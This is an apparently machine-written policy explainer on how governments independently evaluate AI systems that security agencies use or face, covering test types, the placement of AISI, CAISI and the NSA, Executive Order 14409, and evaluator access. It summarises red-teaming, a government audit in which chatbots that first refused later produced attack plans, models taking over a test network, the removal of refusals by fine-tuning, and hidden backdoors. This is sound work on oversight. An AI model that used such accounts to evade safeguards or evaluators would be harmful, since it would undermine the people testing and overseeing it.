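# Independent government evaluation of AI systems that security agencies use and face

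## What it means for a government to evaluate AI systems itself

Government evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of AI systems by a state's own staff to find out what the systems do and how they fail. Armed forces, intelligence services and police forces need such tests because they buy AI, for instance to match faces or sort captured documents, and because they have to defend against people who use it, such as hackers who set a model to look for weaknesses in a network. Officials must decide whether to trust a system or how much to fear one, but the developer holds most of the evidence. It keeps the results of its own tests and employs the engineers who know where the model tends to go wrong.

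Relying on a developer's own tests is a problem even if the developer is honest, because it tests for its own purposes and has a product to sell. An independent evaluation is testing by people who did not build, sell or buy the system and who control their own tests and findings. This definition excludes buyers because a procurement office that has spent years and most of its budget on a system has its own reasons to want it to pass. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing institute, AISI, published before it changed its name in February 2025, adds an argument for having the state do the testing, because government evaluators can draw on information about national security threats that private testers lack. In the same paper, AISI thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe, and it treated a result as a snapshot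 of what one system could do at one time.

Most of the published evidence is British and American, and a few bodies appear in it repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says that more than 100 of its technical staff test leading models before and after companies release them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White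 House*, though most documents use the older abbreviation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and the security of classified systems. Its Director decides which models have crossed a classified threshold of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defence ministries employ operational testers, who try out finished weapons and equipment before the forces take them into general use.

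### Capability, safeguards and operation

In an evaluation, testers give a system set tasks under recorded conditions, score what it does, and compare the score with a baseline such as a human expert or an earlier model. Assurance is a broader term for all the evidence that justifies trusting a system for a stated purpose. One test is seldom enough for assurance, partly because different evaluations measure quite different things.

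A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when its users try hard to get the most from it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an example that AISI announced on 1 December 2026. AISI placed OpenAI models in a cyber range, a simulated company network, and asked them only to take administrative control of the part that held the company's research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models ran without their usual safeguards and faced no human defenders.

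AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' ability, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might well have improved their performance. It doesn't describe the danger to a real organisation well, because the test network had automated protection but no security team, one standard Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A capability evaluation measures ability under stated conditions, so someone still has to work out what that ability would mean elsewhere.

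The effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability has a name, elicitation. It covers careful wording of the instructions, extra training, software tools and computing budget, and AISI admitted in its early account that it was far from reaching the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. It approached the ceiling by several routes:

- Automated question sets cover a great deal of ground in a few days. A language model usually does the marking, against a scheme that experts wrote, and AISI advises against strong claims from this method alone.
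- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a target computer.
- In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. This goes deeper, but it usually covers fewer topics, and each scenario only once.
- Uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only ordinary means such as internet search, and measure how much better the first group does.

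Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a security agency wants to know about weapons advice, because a model may provide a lot of chemistry information and still add little to what a search engine offers. But these studies are slow, and testers must choose harmless tasks that still indicate how much the model would help with harmful ones.

A safeguard test measures how well a system's refusals and filters resist attempts at misuse. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by AISI's Safeguards Team, defines these safeguards as technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. AISI has tested safeguards both before and after release, on models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits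 federal agencies for Congress, tested four widely used chatbots in 2026, each refused at first to supply an attack plan but produced one in under 12 hours.

Capability and safeguards need separate tests because either can change without the other. A model's filters may keep nearly everyone from using its dangerous abilities, and a model with weak filters may have no dangerous abilities at all. The capability result matters much more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because a determined user can train it to stop refusing requests.

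An operational test tries a finished system with its real users in conditions close to those of use. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether weapons or equipment are effective and suitable. Engineers run developmental tests earlier to see whether a system meets its technical specification. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), an operational test instead measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the setting where they will use it.

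A developmental test of a tool that labels vehicles in aerial photographs would establish whether it reaches the accuracy in the contract. An operational test would give the tool to ordinary analysts on a night shift, with poor pictures and the usual workload, and record whether they found what they were looking for and noticed when the tool was wrong. A tool that meets the accuracy requirement could still do badly in the operational test if the analysts stopped checking its labels. For major weapon programmes, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not satisfy the US legal requirement for an operational test.

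### Systems that agencies use and systems that they face

These tests serve two quite different tasks, despite their shared vocabulary. One is evaluating the AI systems that security agencies use, such as face matching, document analysis, targeting support, and software agents that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. The other is evaluating the systems that agencies face in other people's hands, including those used for hacking, forging audio and video, and giving advice on building weapons, as well as the models of rival states.

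When an agency uses a system, the evaluator wants to know how it will perform on an ordinary day, with the agency's own staff and data, and what its mistakes look like. A police force, for example, needs to know how often a face-matching system names the wrong person when the picture comes from a bad street camera. For a system that the agency faces, the evaluator wants to know the most that a particular opponent could do with it. If that opponent is an inexperienced person, AISI recommends test prompts that reflect inexperience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. If it is a well-funded state, the testers need to work much harder to draw out what the system can do.

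The same score can therefore lead to opposite conclusions for a system an agency uses and one it faces. A targeting aid that fails in one case out of twenty may be unusable, while a hacking agent that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty may be a serious threat, because the attacker can run it again. A purchased system that fails a fair test has a fault, but when a model fails to write a working attack, the testers may just have prompted it badly.

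Access also differs between the systems an agency buys and those it faces. When an agency buys a system, it can write testing rights into the contract, and it already has the operators and the operational data, though the vendor may still keep the inner workings to itself. When it faces a system, it may have no relationship with whoever runs it. Open-weight models are easy to test because evaluators can download them and run them on their own machines. AISI compared two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Unreleased commercial models are harder to test because evaluators need the developer's consent. A rival state's military models are harder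 still, and evaluators may have to rely on related published models and intelligence reports.

Sometimes the only evidence an agency has is the damage. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools". The authorities had not yet established who was behind it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

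A National Academies committee gives an example of what can happen when an evaluation wrongly passes a system that an agency uses. An image model mislabels an object because its training data contained nothing like it, and the label then informs a targeting decision. The committee regarded it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data, so testing a system only before purchase is not enough. In 2023 it found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. Wrongly rejecting a sound tool also does harm, because the agency keeps a slower method that may make more mistakes. The agency does, however, control the systems it uses, and can limit them or switch them off.

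It has no such control over what an attacker uses. Evaluators who underrate a hacking model leave defenders unprepared at a time when AI-assisted cyberattacks are reportedly rising. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports Burnham's claim that November 2026 had brought more of these attacks than the previous six months together, but gives no count. Overrating a model may lead a government to spend heavily on the wrong defence or hold back a useful product.

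Both tasks can apply to the same model. A frontier model that finds flaws in software is useful to a government's own network defenders and to the people attacking them, so an agency may need an operational test of the model for defensive use and a capability evaluation of how it could help attackers. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Who pays, who chooses, who holds the data, who may publish

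An evaluating body's independence depends on who pays for the tests, who chooses them, who holds the data and who may publish the results. A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The American operational testers are a useful example because Congress has defined their position in law in unusual detail.

Their weak point is money, because under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code the costs of the required operational tests come out of the funds for the system under test. Every extra trial therefore takes money from a programme whose managers want it to go ahead. As a check, testing of a major programme cannot start until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, has approved the test plan in writing, including its projected funding. Since December 2025 the Secretary of Defense has also been required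 to request enough money for the Director's own office.

AISI and CAISI depend on public budgets, so they don't rely on developers for money but are exposed to political pressure. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, and WSOC-TV reports that CAISI's allocation is about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much.

The choice of tests is often shared. The National Academies describe how the programme office in the US Air Force drafts the master plan for testing. The Director's approval is more a power to reject an inadequate plan than to design a good one. By law, however, the manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the operational test, except in roles they would also fill when the forces use the system in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.

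AISI has more freedom on this point. It chooses which areas of risk to evaluate, and it writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model. CAISI's position is less clear because it renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

Evaluators of frontier models are weakest on data. They need the developer to give them a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the results of the company's internal tests. They also need to keep their own questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the next model on the answers, so AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its sessions. It cannot insist on any of this. AISI has public money and full control of its test designs, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second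 Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access after 17 days.

The operational testers are strongest on publication. The defence committees of Congress must receive the Director's report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it. The Secretary may attach comments but may not edit it. The department cannot take a major programme beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report. The President can dismiss the Director, but must tell both Houses why.

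AISI publishes a good deal, including a long list of caveats on its December test, but its published descriptions mention no comparable protection. Its letter briefing the Prime Minister on the risk of losing control of advanced AI came out after he asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The NSA's threshold is secret, so outsiders can learn that a model has crossed it but can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

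No single arrangement suits every evaluating body. An intelligence agency, for example, could hardly publish as freely as a civilian institute. But the parts of independence protect against different failures. Control over tests and data affects whether findings are correct, and freedom to publish determines whether anyone can act on unwelcome findings.

### From authority to decision

A government that evaluates AI systems itself needs several things, in order. It first needs a legal or ministerial mandate to test and to report. It then needs enough access to the system to see what it can really do, and staff who know how to elicit a model's abilities. The staff need an environment where they can run a hostile or unreliable system without harming anything outside it. Building that environment can take longer than the testing. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its December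 network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The test has to fit the question, and people other than the testers have to check how they reached the result. Finally, an official who can buy or reject the system, restrict it, or strengthen defences against it has to decide what to do, ideally using a threshold they set before seeing the score.

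## Where the evaluating body sits and who decides what it may do and publish

Where a government places an evaluating body largely determines which secrets its staff may see and whose permission they need before they publish. The four main options are a science or standards ministry, an intelligence agency, a defence ministry's test office, and an agency created by statute for the purpose.

### Four possible homes

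Britain and the United States both first placed their evaluating bodies in civilian ministries. Civilian staff can discuss their methods openly and publish their findings, which earns them credibility with researchers and with the companies whose models they test. CAISI worked this way until June 2026. Analysts expected this openness to end if security agencies gained more control, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But a civilian institute is politically weak. It depends on other departments for threat intelligence, it usually can't compel a company to hand over a model, and ministers can change its instructions without asking a legislature.

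An intelligence agency already has cleared staff, secure buildings and first-hand knowledge of how hostile states break into networks, so it can start a secret test immediately. A civilian institute would first have to get clearances for its people. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank that mostly welcomed the order, Rosen and O'Brien warn that bureaucracy slows both hiring and clearance. But hardly anyone outside an intelligence agency can check its work. A signals intelligence agency can also use models that are good at hacking, so it is a likely customer for the systems it judges. Foreign governments may also give its findings little weight. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects very few of them to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

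A defence ministry's test office has soldiers, ranges and real equipment, and commanders tend to believe results from people like themselves. But the testers answer to the minister who wants the weapon. Their remit is also limited to what the forces buy, so they have no particular reason to examine a commercial chatbot that a criminal might use.

A statutory agency's mandate is written into law, so officials can't quietly withdraw it. The law may also require the agency to publish. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* compares AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. But legislatures are slow to pass the laws that create these agencies, and slow to amend them when the technology changes.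 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a US bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

France has combined several of these options. In early 2025 it launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, steers the institute jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. INESIA links existing bodies such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria. This gives it security-cleared staff and academic researchers without years of recruitment, but it depends on those bodies continuing to lend their people.

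| Body | Home | Basis for its work | What happens to its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Science ministry | Ministerial decision; companies grant access by agreement | It publishes many of them, with no known legal protection |
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Commerce Secretary's directives; companies grant access by agreement | It stopped publishing in June 2026 |
| NSA (US) | Defense Department | Executive Order 14409, for frontier models | They are classified; agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
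| INESIA (France) | Prime minister's secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision, without separate legal status | No statute requires publication |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (US) | Defense Department | Title 10 of the U.S. Code | Congress receives them unedited |

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 moved American testing of frontier models towards the NSA, an intelligence agency, but left the civilian institute, CAISI, in existence. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for companies to submit them. These are the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through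 its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Federal Register text requires them to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

The next step is to set a threshold on the benchmark, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director. Read strictly, the phrase refers to where the threshold is set, but Hickok, Rosen and O'Brien take it to include the decision on each model. The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Commerce and NIST are not on this list, so the government's civilian measurement experts, who have a say in designing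 the benchmark, are not guaranteed one in how the NSA uses it.

Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold. Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher, argued in comments collected by Rosen and O'Brien that it should also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability, and the ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he argued, the government could miss a model that is dangerous in other ways but has only ordinary hacking ability.

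Under the voluntary framework, developers may then ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The 30 days run up to the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. A company that offered only one week would still be within the terms. Bearman thought even the full 30 days might be too short, since outside evaluators working with frontier companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had.

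Because the access period counts back from a planned release, the scheme does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. O'Brien pointed out that companies usually deploy their strongest models internally, often long before releasing them to the public, and he wanted the NSA to include these models whatever the company's release plans.

The last clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3, and the order's general provisions do not affect the powers agencies already have by law. The government used such a power within weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recounts that between June and early August an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released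 GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before wider release. She suspects that companies co-operate because they have concluded that resisting would be worse for them. The Congressional Research Service likewise suggested that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. Participation is therefore voluntary in law, but developers know that the government can harm their business if they refuse.

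The order also provides no new money, so its tasks depend on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark.

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies met their deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read it or when companies would begin to use it. An official confirmed only that the framework was complete and that the White House would meet industry partners to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

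Semafor's *View* reports that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper software. If so, the framework leaves out foreign companies' open-weight models, which attackers can use as easily as anyone else. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in early September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

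*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director would not name the companies taking part. By then the secrecy had become a grievance. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies in September and criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The suit alleges that an undisclosed test could conceal political manipulation of AI companies. No proof of this has been published, but the allegation is hard to rebut while outsiders cannot see the test.

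### The dispute over CAISI

CAISI's troubles started before the order. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal account in the Hindustan Times. The Associated Press describes his departure as a firing. At about the same time the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters attributed this to a report in The Information, which relied on a senior Commerce official.

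In May CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, though the centre kept evaluating models internally. The Hindustan Times article attributes most of this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the sequence of events is better established than the officials' motives.

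Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and some officials thought Cairncross also wanted more control over the work himself. Other officials resented this push because they thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried less about who ran the tests than about overzealous testing, which he said could slow the release of new models. A White House spokeswoman denied that there was a split and said the entire administration was working closely together.

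OpenAI sided with CAISI and talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. In the week of the order, it published a policy blueprint asking for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading companies. The company has its own interest in the matter, since a developer may well prefer familiar civilian testers to security officials who might hold up a release. But its support suggests that CAISI's public reports had not driven developers away.

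The halt was supposed to last until agencies had implemented the order. They finished the framework by 1 August, but publication did not resume. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. By then the next director had also resigned, after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting in his place. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

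The chain of command had also become uncertain. In October, Reuters reported, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees could alter findings or tone them down to please the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President. A body close to the President may get a larger budget but also find it harder to tell him something unwelcome. An informal reporting line makes the effect of the move harder to judge because no document sets out who may overrule whom.

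### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body above all of these, to co-ordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Sacks is among the outside participants.

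The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal's description of its charter, the Force will also review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and propose improvements under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect the Force to leave the main work of managing risk to industry. The President can extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

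These tasks are review and advice, and the published accounts mention no testing. Clayton's own priority has been incident reporting. In a 17 October television interview covered by MeriTalk (2026), he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force was considering whether to make reports from developers mandatory. Learning about incidents sooner would help evaluators choose what to test, but it can't replace testing because incident reports arrive after the damage.

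Clayton's powers have grown since. On 23 November Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), citing Axios, reported that he would also run the White House cybersecurity office until the Senate confirmed a successor. That office is consulted on which models count as covered. For the time being, one official oversees the intelligence agencies, speaks for the White House on cybersecurity and is writing the recommendations on how the government should oversee AI. This may well speed up decisions, but few people in the executive branch can contradict him.

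Companies are also building their own checks under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in late September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and that the committee overseeing those teams should meet by 31 January 2027. In the Associated Press article, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies also hire their own evaluators. The Force's report would be a good place to answer this question.

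### Independence in law

An Act of Congress defines the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whereas CAISI has no such statute. The Director runs the Pentagon office that oversees field tests of major weapons, and reports to the Secretary of Defense without needing any other official's approval. The Director must also report to Congress each year, including on whether the money and facilities for testing are adequate. When CAISI's reports stopped, members of Congress had to ask why. The defence committees have a legal right to receive the Director's reports on major programmes unedited, and a weapon cannot go into full production until its report has been delivered.

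The law does much less to protect the Director's staff. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by statute, and argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The law says the Director shall have enough professional staff to carry out the duties of the post, but it gives no number, and the Secretary acted on his own view of what was enough.

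The cut did not change the Director's legal powers. The office can still reject a poor test plan and send Congress a critical report. But with half the people, it must look at fewer programmes or look at each one less closely, and a report that no one had time to research properly is less likely to be very critical. Hegseth could halve the office without a change to the statute, though a Secretary would have to break the law to suppress a particular finding.

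The Secretary's newer duty to request enough money for the office gives Congress a figure to debate each year, although the Secretary still makes the first judgement of what is enough. A law for an AI evaluating body could go further by setting a minimum number of technical staff, or by letting the body send its own budget estimate to the legislature. Either would make a cut visible before it took effect. However, a fixed staff minimum could become outdated, since the right size for a body that tests AI may change a good deal in a few years.

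### Secrecy and public findings

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. Hickok, who opposes most of the arrangement, grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of developers' training data. The Semafor column argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government an early look at coming models. This could help it both attack and defend, and the government would want to keep that advantage private in any case. The column also plays down what the public is missing, arguing that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

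If the tests are immature, that can also be a reason to publish, because outside researchers are most likely to find the faults and need to see at least the methods to do so. The head-start argument is sounder, but it justifies temporarily withholding particular findings and does little to justify hiding who took part or how the process works. It also strengthens the worry about having an intelligence agency as evaluator, because an agency that hopes to use the weaknesses it finds has a reason not to tell the defenders who would like to repair them.

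One argument for publishing findings is accountability. Hickok notes that the government approves drugs and checks vehicle safety through some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually inspect. The order has no equivalent. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role, so a small company or an academic can't tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that urged the White House to release the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

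There is also a practical argument, which may be the better one for people who care mainly about security. Most of the networks that an AI-assisted attacker would target belong to companies, hospitals and local utilities. Many of the people who defend them have no security clearance, and Hickok notes that even security staff at major American infrastructure companies will not learn the results. The order provides for trusted partners to get early access to the models, but a hospital that is not among them will be told nothing.

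Those on the security side reply that published results can help attackers. A report that one model breaks into networks twice as often as its rivals would help an attacker choose between them, particularly if the better model has open weights. Publication could also make companies less willing to submit models voluntarily, though the available evidence mostly favours publication. OpenAI supplied the models for AISI's December network test even though AISI publishes many of its results. CAISI issued public reports until June while OpenAI and Anthropic maintained relationships with it that dated back to the Biden administration, and CAISI has so far kept access to their models. Neither case proves that developers would tolerate a seriously damaging report, such as one that led a large customer to cancel a contract.

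De Mooy proposes a public screen for AI, based on computing power or on stated capabilities, that would tell developers whether to expect a review, while the tests that follow remain secret. American export control has used a similar division for decades. Regulators published the thresholds, such as the key length above which encryption software came under the rules, and kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government broke codes.

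The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but nobody can read a model's hacking ability from its specification, and test results depend on how hard the testers try. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to check but would miss a small model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. A threshold based on capabilities would catch that model, but only after someone had tested it, so developers would need a published description of the test that let them run it themselves without revealing the questions. An evaluating body could also publish how many models it reviewed, which areas it tested and how many models crossed the threshold, without naming any techniques. None of this would let outsiders check whether a particular classified judgement was right. For that, a legislature would need members and staff cleared to read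 the full results, and a legal right to receive them like the one the defence committees have for weapons tests.

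## How evaluators get access to the systems they test

Even with a clear mandate, an evaluating body can only test what it has access to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people tend to group together as access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. A body may have a lot of one and very little of the others.

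### From the public interface to the training records

The shallowest access is the public interface, the website or API that any customer uses. Evaluators can test the system as ordinary users encounter it, including how well its refusals and filters withstand attempts to bypass them. When the model refuses a question, they often can't tell whether it could have answered, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. Testing also starts after release, so a bad result comes too late to delay it.

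An early interface is a similar connection that the developer opens before release, so evaluators can warn the developer while there is still time to act. But the filters still hide some of the model's ability, and the developer may keep changing the model during the tests.

A developer can go further and supply a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often called a helpful-only model, and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. This makes a serious capability evaluation possible, because a failure is then much more likely to mean that the model lacks the ability. Safeguard tests still need the normal version. Evaluators also still see only inputs and outputs, which is known as black-box access. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on which techniques they use. Charnock and colleagues add that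 black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let evaluators read it in full. Evaluators can often tell from the reasoning whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or lacked the ability, and they may find dangerous ideas that never reach the answer. However, the reasoning may leave out things that affected the answer. Evaluators can also use logs of the filters' decisions to see which requests the filters stopped and at what point.

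Developers can also help evaluators study rare behaviour by sharing the probabilities that a language model assigns, at each step, to every possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

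Evaluators with fine-tuning access can continue the model's training on their own examples. This access matters most for models that users will be able to alter, because an opponent could fine-tune them too. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training had only hidden, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. Evaluators can see that the behaviour has changed, but they learn little about what inside the model caused the change.

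To read and change a model's internal state as it runs, evaluators need its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model) or a controlled connection that lets them work on the weights without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which changing this state uncovered harmful abilities that prompting had not revealed. But the weights don't include a list of the data used to train the model.

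The training records fill part of this gap. They include the make-up of the training data, the filters applied to it, and the developer's own test reports and transcripts. If evaluators know how much of the data dealt with, for example, dangerous chemistry, they can guess where to look. Transcripts of internal tests can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. In practice evaluators may get far less. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was of some use, but METR could not check it. Even with a full set of records, evaluators would have to trust that the developer had left nothing out.

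The levels don't always come in this order. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights but usually keeps the training data private, while the developer of a closed model may share test reports but no weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update, some view of the internals for a large jump in ability, and full access where a decision to release depends on the result. But someone has to know how large the jump is before choosing the level, and at that stage the only evidence usually comes from the developer.

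### Voluntary agreements

Most government access to unreleased models comes from agreements that either side can presumably leave. CAISI has such agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda of understanding. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

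The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. They allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use questions based on secret intelligence without showing them to the developer. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning, weights or a minimum testing period. The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret, because a few days of standard questions and a month of work by specialists would each count as one.

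Microsoft says it has signed an agreement with AISI, much like its American one, to work with government scientists on testing for unexpected behaviour and to build shared datasets, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. AISI's early access put Britain well ahead of its neighbours in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. AISI tested the model and published an assessment within about a week of the announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model itself.

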